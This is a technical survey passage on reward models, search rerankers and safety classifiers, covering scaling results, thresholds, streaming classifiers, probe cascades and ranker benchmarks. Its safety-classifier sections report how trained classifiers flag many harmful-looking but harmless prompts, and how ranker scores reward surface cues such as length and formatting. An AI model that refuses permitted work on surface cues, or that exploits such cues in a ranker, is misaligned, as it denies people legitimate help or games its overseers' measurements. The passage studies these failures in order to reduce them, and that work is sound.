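JudgeBench, which uses pairs from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, was the one clear exception to the trend. The 4-billion-parameter ranker scored 69.5 and the 1.7-billion-parameter ranker scored 72.9. The coding scores are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests that there were only 42 coding pairs. If so, the smaller model's 4.7-point lead on code is a difference of two pairs, and a developer would need a larger test to compare neighbouring sizes.

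### Do larger score-head models ever do worse?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *RM-R1* that two developers' smaller score-head models beat their larger ones in average accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 73.9 and its 20-billion-parameter one 73.6. Skywork's earlier rankers scored 77.5 at 8 billion parameters and 73.8 at 27 billion. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 77.1, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

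These examples show that parameter count is a poor guide when choosing between finished reward models, but they don't show that making a given ranker larger makes it worse. The InternLM2 models are practically tied. The two Skywork rankers have different base models, Llama and Gemma, so comparing them mixes the effects of size and model family. Most of the smaller Skywork ranker's lead also comes from RMB, where it scored 69.3 and the larger one scored 60.2. When Liu and colleagues tested updated versions of both, the larger one was ahead on RMB, 69.4 to 66.6.

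RM-R1 is a family of generative judges that reason before giving a verdict. For a question about mathematics or code, the judge first solves the problem, then compares both responses with its own solution. For a chat question, it writes a list of weighted criteria and applies them. Chen and colleagues trained it to do this on about 8,700 worked examples from stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

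| Starting model | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 73.9 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5, already trained to reason by DeepSeek | 69.2 | 79.6 | 81.5 |

Averaged over the same three benchmarks, the instruction-tuned judges gained 3.9 points from the first increase in size and 3.4 from the second. The models that could already reason scored lower at the smallest size but caught up as size increased, so the better starting point also depends on size.

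Chen and colleagues also found that the training itself helped larger models more, the opposite of what happened with the label-token readouts. One plausible reason is that a large model already does most of what it can in a single pass, while training it to reason lets it use abilities it can't use in one pass. The evidence for a steady trend is weak, though, because the researchers drew a straight line through only three measured sizes, and the values for 3 and 72 billion parameters are projections.

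Letting a judge write more gives some of the same benefit as making it larger. Chen and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model became more accurate as they raised its output limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. At 32 billion parameters, a version trained on the same data to give only the verdict averaged 77.4, which was 3.8 points below the version trained to reason. That difference is slightly larger than the gain from increasing the model's size from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters.

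### Forecasting from small models

Training several small rankers takes much less compute than training one large one, so it would be useful to predict the large ranker's results from those of the small ones. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this for POLAR, a family of decoder-only rankers.

POLAR's first training stage needs no human labels. The ranker reads a prompt with two responses and scores how likely they are to come from the same language model. Each training example has two responses from one model and a third from another, and the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the score of the matching pair above that of the mismatched pair. Dou and colleagues then fine-tune the ranker on human rankings, so that it scores how close a response is to a good reference answer.

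They trained five sizes, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted this power law to the validation loss:

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. For 1 billion parameters, the natural logarithm of N is 20.72, and multiplying it by −0.0425 gives −0.881. The exponential of that is 0.414, so

L(1 billion) = 0.9 × 0.414 ≈ 0.373

The same steps for 7 billion parameters give

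L(7 billion) = 0.9 × 0.382 ≈ 0.343

A model seven times as large should therefore have a loss about 8% lower. At a loss of 0.373, the ranker typically gives the correct pair a probability of exp(−0.373), or 0.69, compared with 0.71 at a loss of 0.343.

Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.0425), or 0.971, a drop of about 3%. Halving the loss would take 23.5 doublings, or a model about 12 million times as large. The constant 0.9 has only one significant digit, so the forecast losses could be off by about 5%, but the ratio of the losses at two sizes doesn't depend on that constant.

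The formula fits the five models very closely (R² = 0.989), but the loss apparently measures how well the ranker tells language models apart, which isn't what rankers are used for. The formula predicts a 5.6% lower loss at 7 billion parameters than at 1.8 billion, yet the two sizes performed about the same in tests of human preference. On science and technology questions, they beat the best competing ranker by 24.9 and 26.2 points, with the help of a reference answer that the competitors had not been trained to use. The larger ranker did work better for guiding the training of other models, and Dou and colleagues suspect that preference tests miss some of what a good ranker can do.

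### Search rerankers

For search, Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the ranking score directly in *Scaling Laws for Reranking in Information Retrieval*. They used encoders rather than decoders, from the Ettin family built by Weller and colleagues. They fine-tuned six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on 100,000 MS MARCO queries. Each model then reranked the top 100 results from BM25, a standard keyword search method.

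The score is NDCG@10. If a query has one relevant passage, the reranker earns 1/log₂(rank + 1) for it, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.33 for seventh. Anything below tenth place earns nothing. The researchers fitted

score = a − b × N^(−c)

where a is a ceiling that the score approaches as N grows. Unlike a loss, a ranking score can't improve forever. The reranker also can't recover a passage that BM25 left out of the top 100.

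They fitted the curve to the scores of the models with up to 150 million parameters and used it to forecast the scores of the two larger ones. They did this for each of three losses, which train the reranker on single passages, pairs and whole lists. The table gives their 95% forecast ranges beside the actual scores.

| Training loss | 400M forecast | 400M actual | 1B forecast | 1B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
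| Single passages | 0.339–0.347 | 0.352 | 0.342–0.350 | 0.358 |
| Pairs | 0.362–0.369 | 0.373 | 0.363–0.371 | 0.378 |
| Lists | 0.343–0.356 | 0.365 | 0.344–0.360 | 0.373 |

Seetharaman and colleagues call the forecasts accurate, and the typical error is only 0.015 to 0.018. But the curve underestimated the larger models, whose six actual scores were all above the forecast range. The error is also larger than the gain from increasing model size from 400 million to 1 billion parameters, which was only 0.005 to 0.009. Developers can use such a forecast to estimate roughly how good a large reranker will be, but not to decide whether the larger of two models is worth the cost.

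A second formula, which also includes the amount of training, instead gave forecasts that were too high in five of six cases. Its forecast was almost exactly right for the largest model trained on lists (0.3731 against 0.3733) but 0.022 too high for the same model trained on single passages.

NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, was easier to forecast than a loss computed from the same rankers' scores, and the loss moved erratically as models grew. NDCG depends only on the order of the passages, but the loss also changes when the scores spread out or bunch together. NDCG is therefore the better metric to extrapolate for a reranker, even though it changes in jumps.

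The researchers also compared models trained with the same amount of computation. Training a 68-million-parameter model on all the data takes as much computation as training a 400-million-parameter model on about a sixth of it. With the loss on pairs, the small model scored better on all five measures of ranking. With the loss on single passages, it scored better on three and nearly tied on the other two, and with the loss on lists, the large model scored better on all five. When computation for training is limited, a smaller reranker trained on more data can be the better choice, depending on the loss.

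The general trend probably applies to decoders too, though the exact curves may not, because Weller and colleagues found that Ettin decoders gained about as much as encoders in first-stage search. From 150 million to 1 billion parameters, decoders gained 4.0 points and encoders gained 3.4.

Ma and colleagues compared larger decoders directly by training RankLLaMA from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The first three rows below are MS MARCO passage tests. BEIR is a collection of search tasks from other fields, on which neither model had trained.

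| Test | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO development queries | 44.9 | 45.2 |
| TREC 2019 (43 queries) | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| TREC 2020 (54 queries) | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| BEIR, average of 13 datasets | 56.6 | 56.5 |

Nearly doubling the model's size raised scores by half a point or less on familiar data and did not raise the average on the unfamiliar data in BEIR. The 13-billion-parameter model did better on nine of the 13 BEIR datasets, but large losses on two others cancelled those gains. The score fell from 56.0 to 50.8 on ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counterargument to a given argument, and from 85.0 to 81.7 on Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions. On the other eleven datasets, the larger model was ahead by an average of 0.7 points.

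Neither task is much like matching a question to a passage that answers it. Perhaps the larger model learned the notion of relevance in MS MARCO more thoroughly and applied it where it didn't fit, but one training run per size isn't enough to establish that.

On the MS MARCO development queries, a 110-million-parameter encoder that Ma and colleagues list for comparison scored 43.7, only 1.2 points below a model more than 60 times its size, although the two models reranked results from different first-stage searches. The difference was larger on TREC 2020, where the encoder scored 72.7 and the larger model scored 77.4. The TREC judgments are more detailed, so the development queries may understate the benefit of the larger model.

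## Training a safety classifier

Unlike a reranker, a safety classifier needs a threshold, and the system blocks or reports every text that scores above it. If the threshold is too high, harmful texts get through. If it is too low, the system blocks legitimate users or wastes reviewers' time. Harmful texts are rare in real traffic, so false alarms are a much bigger problem than one would expect from test scores.

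### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

harmful prompts flagged = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

harmless prompts flagged = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct. Detecting every harmful prompt would barely change that share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

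The share of flags that are right also depends on how common harm is. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports a harassment rate of 0.88% in production traffic. At that rate, 46% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful texts than real traffic does. This classifier would have an F1 of 97% on a test set where half the texts are harmful, but 16% on the million prompts above.

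The classifier's probabilities are misleading for the same reason. If it learned from data that was half harmful, a well-calibrated probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a prompt is harmful. If real traffic has 999 harmless prompts for every harmful one, those odds fall to 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%. A developer who knows the true rate can correct for this by subtracting log(999), about 6.9, from every logit. The correction assumes that the harmful and harmless texts in the training data resemble those in real traffic.

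### Written verdicts and trained scores

Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is an early safety classifier that writes its verdict as text. It is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to read a list of harm categories and a conversation, then write "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the violated categories if the verdict is "unsafe". The probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as a score.

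The team trained the model on about three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. In some examples, they removed the violated categories from the list in the prompt and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the listed categories.

The Llama Guard paper compares classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier can find most harmful texts with few false alarms. On Meta's test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, the moderation service was slightly ahead, 0.856 to 0.847. Each classifier scored higher on the data labelled under its own developer's policy.

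Newer models often reason before giving a verdict, which makes their scores harder to use. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) compares such models with Iris, a classifier from the AI company Reflection that gives a separate score for each of 14 harm categories. The threshold for each model was the lowest one that flagged at most 5% of safe items.

At its default threshold, Iris had an F1 of 88.8% on user requests, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a reasoning model, had 88.5%. Under the 5% limit, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The reasoning models' probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. If 8% of safe items and most harmful ones all score almost exactly 1, raising the threshold enough to exclude some of those safe items will also exclude many harmful ones. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

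The comparison favours Iris because it uses Reflection's own benchmark and policy. Iris was trained on the policy, while most of its competitors were given it in a prompt. On public benchmarks that the team filtered to match the policy, the best reasoning model had a slightly higher average F1 than Iris but used several times as much compute. The 5% limit on false positives is also loose for live traffic. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a million requests would produce 786 correct detections and up to 49,950 false alarms.

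When a classifier has many categories, a harmful text in its training data may lack some of the labels that apply to it. A request labelled as fraud, for example, probably also involves illegal activity, even if no one labelled it that way. Ovalle and colleagues therefore treat a missing label on a harmful text as unknown and leave it out of the loss, except for at most one unrelated category, which they mark as negative.

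### Disagreement about what is harmful

Choosing a threshold doesn't settle what counts as harmful. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for texts that reasonable policies would treat differently. The team trained some models on a larger share of safe examples and others on a larger share of unsafe ones, then applied this label to texts on which the models disagreed.

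Users can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On requests from the Aegis safety dataset, the 4-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 90.8% in strict mode and 76.3% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation data, it had an F1 of 68.3% in strict mode and 80.7% in loose mode. A low score on a public benchmark may therefore mean only that the benchmark's labels follow a different policy from the classifier's.

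OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes open models that take a developer's written policy and a text as input each time they run, reason about how the policy applies, and output a conclusion. A new policy therefore needs no new labels or retraining.

In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, safety training raised the 20-billion-parameter model's F1 on OpenAI's moderation data from 78.7% to 82.9%. The safety-trained 120-billion-parameter model also scored 82.9%, so the larger size did not help on this test.

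OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a reasoning model. Safety reasoning also uses a lot of compute, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company reduces the compute needed by using small classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model reviews.

Other developers limit how much the model writes. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks a text against several policies and writes its reasoning only for those it predicts will be difficult. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) lets the operator switch between a quick verdict for filtering and written reasoning for audits.

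### Scoring a reply as it streams

Chatbots display replies as they generate them, so a classifier that waits for the complete text may act too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic classifier with a linear head that gives a new score after every token. The system stops the reply as soon as a score passes the threshold. Because of the causal mask, each new token takes little extra computation.

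The training examples come from language models that follow a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. Each label covers a whole reply, and the loss is

loss = λ × next-token loss + sum over t of cross-entropy(label, p_t)

where p_t is the predicted probability, after t tokens, that the full reply is harmful. The constant λ sets how strongly training preserves the model's ability to predict text.

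Whole-reply labels cause trouble when two replies share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful. This loss pushes the prediction for the opening towards 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid this by giving each token's loss the weight

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / sum of exp(z / τ) over all positions

where z_t is the average logit over the last 16 tokens and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a position with a logit of −4 gets about 1/400 of the weight of one with a logit of 2. The model can therefore call the opening harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless reply carries a heavy penalty.

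Averaging the logits also keeps one odd token from ending a reply. This matters more in long replies, because the classifier can make a mistake at every token. If it had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm at each token, it would wrongly stop about 5% of 500-token replies.

Another approach is to label individual tokens. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), Qwen3Guard's developers do this for its streaming version. They look for the first unsafe token in each unsafe reply by generating continuations from every point and scoring them with the version that writes verdicts. This gives more precise labels than marking the whole reply, but generating the continuations takes a lot of compute.

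### A cheap scorer in front of a larger one

Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the added compute with a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier.

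The team's first cascade ran a small classifier on every exchange and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade used an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounted for about 77% of that.

The team then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a score head applied to vectors the chatbot has already computed. They estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In production, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so average compute fell to about 0.055 units, an eighth of what it was before.

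| System | Relative compute | Share of queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe saves compute but doesn't reduce refusals compared with the earlier cascade. These systems guarded different chatbots, so small differences in refusal rates may not mean much. The refusal rate of 0.05% of queries comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and includes correct refusals as well as false alarms. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, cites an Anthropic estimate that the classifiers add roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

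The larger classifier can't catch anything the probe misses. If the probe forwards 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger classifier catches 97% of those, the system catches 95%. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low, since a false alarm there only uses extra compute. For exchanges that reach the second stage, Cunningham and colleagues combine the two logits, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the larger classifier's by 0.45. This works well because the larger classifier's errors overlap less with the probe's than with those of another separate classifier.

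Heads on frozen layers did poorly at ranking preferences, but this probe almost matched a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 at detecting recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information. This is probably partly because the probe reads every layer, since its accuracy fell when it read fewer. Ovalle and colleagues also found that probes on layer 18 of their 32-layer model detected harm better than probes on the last layer. They discarded the 14 layers above layer 18 when they built Iris.

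### A controlled comparison of training choices

Published safety classifiers differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely shows which choice mattered. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) trained the 400-million-parameter Ettin encoder and decoder on the same 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, which people had labelled safe or unsafe. Before training, the researchers found that 219 of the 1,964 test prompts also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with different labels. Removing these duplicates and some unusable rows left 1,709 test prompts.

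The experiments compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for three kinds of output: a label from a classification head, a one-word verdict, and a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. Ministral 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model from Mistral, wrote the reasons used for training after reading each prompt and its label. The encoder can't generate text, so it used only the classification head. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe prompts) over 15 random seeds, or nine for the models that give reasons.

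| Model and output | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Decoder, head | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Decoder, verdict | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7 | 82.6 |

Choosing between a classification head and a one-word verdict changed the score by less than a point, which could be noise. In the setups without a written reason, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points, but the learning rates explain the encoder's gap. After the team tuned both learning rates in the same way, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which is equivalent under the two-point margin they had set in advance. They did not repeat this search for the decoder.

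Training the LoRA decoder to give a reason after its verdict raised its accuracy by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.4). With full fine-tuning, the gain was 1.3 points, too small to separate from noise. Because the verdict comes first, the reason can affect it only through training. A developer can therefore run the classifier without any extra computation by stopping generation after the one-word verdict.

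Some of the 4.0-point gain from including the reason may be due to a poorly tuned baseline. Halving the verdict-only model's learning rate raised its accuracy by 1.7 points, which reduces the gain to 2.3 points. The team didn't retrain the reason model at the lower rate, so the gain with both models well tuned is unknown.

The team replaced the reasons with other sentences to find out why reasons help. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that each model flagged.

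| Sentence after the verdict | Accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2 | 58.1% |
| A reason for any other prompt | 80.3 | 44.3% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1 | 40.7% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7 | 29.1% |

A longer target alone doesn't help. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred updates, and after that the sentence added almost nothing to the loss. Mismatched reasons kept part of the gain, perhaps because they stayed hard to predict and so kept adding to the loss. The rest of the gain seems to depend on what the reason says about the prompt. The intermediate results are less certain because the team ran the substitutes on a later version of its software, and a shift of less than half a point between versions could change the interpretation of those results.

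### Trained classifiers against a prompted model

Alderete and colleagues also tested Ministral 3 8B with a short instruction and no further training. The ranges below cover all eight trained models in the main experiment, and the results for Ministral 3 8B are based on its one-word verdict.

| Test | Trained 400M models | Prompted 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, balanced accuracy | 78.0–84.6 | 76.8 |
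| ToxicChat (real chatbot queries), balanced accuracy | 75.4–86.3 | 80.2 |
| WildJailbreak (synthetic adversarial and plain prompts), balanced accuracy | 54.5–69.6 | 77.7 |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts flagged | 27.1–66.0% | 2.6% |
| OR-Bench, harmful prompts flagged | 72.4–93.0% | 94.7% |

Every model trained on a dataset beat the 8B model on prompts from that dataset. The fully fine-tuned encoder led by 7.8 points. The other models with heads led by 1.2 to 5.8 points, which the researchers don't treat as reliable differences. Most of the uncertainty arises because the 8B model's accuracy depends on the wording of its instruction.

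The order reverses on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. OR-Bench includes harmless prompts that look alarming, such as a request for a film scene in which a scientist runs ethical, safe experiments. The trained models flagged 27% to 66% of these prompts, while the 8B model flagged 2% to 3%, depending on its output format.

Raising the threshold would not solve this, because the models with heads often score a harmless prompt above a harmful one. Any threshold low enough to flag the harmful prompt then flags the harmless one too. When the team set these models' thresholds to catch as many harmful OR-Bench prompts as the 8B did, the models flagged 30% to 87% of the harmless ones.

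Training the LoRA decoder to write a reason cut its false-alarm rate on OR-Bench from 66% to 29%, while the share of harmful prompts it caught rose from 82% to 88%. But false-alarm rates typically had a standard deviation of about 15 points between seeds, compared with 1 to 2 points for accuracy on Aegis. A developer who trains only one model could easily get a much better or worse rate than the average.

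A cascade could combine the two kinds of classifier, with the prompted model checking the prompts that the trained model flags and clearing many of the false alarms. It would not catch harmful prompts that the trained model missed, so the trained model's threshold for flagging would still have to be low.

The study can't show that prompting is better than training in general. The 8B model is about 20 times larger and comes from another model family, and its pretraining data may have included the test prompts. Fine-tuning it on Aegis would have helped separate the effect of training from that of size, but nobody did this. The trained models learned from a single dataset, in which 59% of the prompts were unsafe, and they classified only prompts, not replies.

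More varied training data might prevent many of the false alarms. The Qwen Team pairs dangerous requests with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a cake", so that the model doesn't learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Ovalle and colleagues included prompts from OR-Bench and WildJailbreak in their training data. Repeating Alderete and colleagues' experiment with such data, and with larger Ettin models, would show how much of the reversal comes from the narrow training set and how much from the models' size.

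## Testing a ranker before use

Alderete and colleagues' small safety classifiers beat a prompted model on familiar prompts, but on a new test they flagged far more harmless prompts than the prompted model did. Rankers can fail in the same way, so developers need several kinds of test, and it makes sense to start with those that need the fewest resources.

| Test, in order | What a developer learns from it |
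|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | Whether training worked |
| Pairs from new sources | Whether the ranker learned more than one group's habits |
| Picking the best of several responses | How often at least one bad response outscores the good one |
| Calibration | Whether the size of a score gap means anything |
| Rewording and reordering | Whether accidental details change the ranking |
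| Matched pairs | Which surface features raise the score |

### Familiar pairs, then new ones

The developer should first test the ranker on pairs from held-out prompts, so that no prompt appears in both the training and test pairs. Test accuracy far below training accuracy suggests overfitting, and test accuracy near 50% often means there is a bug. An accuracy of 75% on 1,000 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points, so small tests can't distinguish rankers with similar accuracy.

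If annotators tended to pick longer answers, a ranker that scores answers by length will also do well on the held-out pairs. Testing on pairs from other sources can expose this. In Razin and colleagues' tests, implicit rewards ranked 97% of familiar mathematics pairs correctly, but only 52% of mathematics pairs from another benchmark.

New sources can have their own cues that give away the better response. *RewardBench* (2024) has one better and one worse response per prompt. In its mathematics pairs, every right solution had its final answer in a box, and every wrong one had it under an "Answer" heading. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, and in one case accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%.

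*UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for such patterns in the newer RewardBench 2. In the benchmark's Focus section, nine of the ten strongest clues were features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. A developer can check any benchmark for such clues by trying a trivial rule on it, such as "pick the shorter answer". If the rule does nearly as well as the ranker, the ranker's score is weak evidence that it ranks well.

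### Why pairwise accuracy flatters

Most uses of a ranker involve more than two candidates. Suppose a prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the ranker scores the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time. If the three comparisons are independent, it puts the right answer first with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. With fifteen wrong answers, the figure is 21%.

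The three comparisons are usually not independent, because they all use the same score for the right answer. If the ranker underrates that answer, it will probably lose several comparisons at once. The failures then fall on fewer prompts, so the ranker picks the right answer more often than the 73% expected under independence. The figure can range from 70% if the failures never coincide to 90% if they always do. It is about 78% if all four scores vary independently and are normally distributed with the same spread.

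### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses four candidates per prompt in five of its six sections, so guessing scores 25% in those sections. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, and the team checked that none of them appeared in twenty common benchmarks. The last column gives the scores of the best ranker in the paper, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

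| Section | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers | Best ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach the wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They wrongly comply or refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different prompt | 98.4 |
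| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several others are right | 81.2 |

Rankers scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. By the calculation above, adding two wrong answers would alone lower a ranker's score from 90% to about 73–78%, so most of the drop could occur even if the new prompts were not much harder.

To see whether RewardBench 2 predicts practical results, Malik and colleagues had 113 rankers choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The rankers' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. But the rankers varied widely in quality, so the high correlation doesn't guarantee that the better of two strong rankers will have the higher score.

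The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less reliably. In tests with 17 rankers, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chat models, as long as the ranker and the chat model came from the same line of models and used similar prompts. When they came from different lines, some of the highest-scoring rankers gave poor results.

### What the size of a score means

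Accuracy depends only on which item in a pair scores higher, so it doesn't measure calibration. To test calibration, a developer groups held-out pairs by score gap and measures the calibration error. Temperature scaling can reduce this error.

The Ties section tests whether a ranker gives similar scores to equally good answers, which ordinary pairs can't show. It uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 2.1, "green" 1.7 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0, the gap is 0.7 and the spread is 0.4, so the ranker passes.

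Some uses also compare scores between prompts, as when a developer keeps only the best responses in a large dataset. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how well a ranker does this, because it compares only responses to the same prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this by pooling 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts, keeping the 30% with the highest scores and averaging their human ratings, which run from 0 to 4.

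Six rankers with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. This didn't change the ranking of responses within any prompt, but it lowered the selected responses' average rating by 0.07 to 0.33. The original scores had therefore contained useful information about which prompts had better responses, although the pairwise loss doesn't train for this.

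A ranker with higher pairwise accuracy can select worse responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. The version without the target had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected were rated 0.12 points lower on average.

Cut-offs don't transfer well between datasets. A cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of the HelpSteer data kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-off kept 46% to 60% for five of the six rankers. A developer who uses a fixed cut-off should reset it for each new source of data.

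### Rewording and reordering

Two equally accurate rankers can differ greatly in how much they depend on the wording of the prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) took four responses to the same request, each in a different style, and had language models write a new prompt for each response that made it the best fit. In one case, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers. Each prompt comes in three wordings with the same meaning.

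The ranker counts as consistent on a prompt only if it ranks the four responses in the same order under all three wordings.

| Ranker | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 8B, score head | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, asked to rank the list | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, asked to rate each response | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, asked to rank the list | 58.2 | 36.8 | 1.6 |

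The first two models were almost equally accurate, but rewording the prompt changed the larger model's ranking in five of six cases. Zhou and Li suggest that writing out a whole ranking at once makes it sensitive to small changes, since four responses have 24 possible orders. Asking the same model to rate responses one at a time made it more consistent but much less accurate.

The best-of-four results also test the independence assumption. If the comparisons were independent, 70% accuracy on each would put the right response first 34% of the time. The actual figure is 49%, close to the 47% from the calculation with normal scores.

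Consistency is a strict measure, since swapping the third and fourth responses counts as a failure even though the top choice stays the same. It also has to be read together with accuracy, because a ranker that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent but would pick the right response exactly 25% of the time. Two chat models tuned with DPO showed a milder form of this problem, with consistency of 56% and 59% but pairwise accuracy of only about 55%.

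A developer whose ranker reads several responses together should also shuffle them and repeat the test. Even rankers that score one response at a time can be sensitive to order when the prompt contains a list. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that moving the right option among positions A to D of a multiple-choice question changed the results of all five rankers tested, with differences of 2% to 28%.

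Wu and colleagues tried 28 changes that should not affect which response is better, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. They also trained a ranker to give paraphrases similar scores. The table compares it with an ordinary ranker.

| RewardBench category | Original pairs, ordinary | Original pairs, paraphrase-trained | Altered pairs, ordinary | Altered pairs, paraphrase-trained |
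|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Training on paraphrases helped with kinds of change it had not included, but it lowered accuracy on the original pairs. Wu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy drops less when the text changes. For safety, the paraphrase-trained ranker is less accurate on both the original and the changed text, and its drop is smaller only because its accuracy on the original text was lower.

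### Matched pairs

To find out whether a surface feature affects the score, a developer changes that feature in one response and keeps everything else as similar as possible. *DynaCF* (2026) compares two score gaps:

gap before = r(better) − r(worse)

gap after = r(better, rewritten) − r(worse)

The test measures how far the score gap between the better and worse responses moves and whether it turns negative, which means the ranker now picks the worse response. A quicker check is to correlate scores with simple counts, such as the characters, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses. But longer answers are often more complete, and a correlation can't separate the effect of length from that of completeness.

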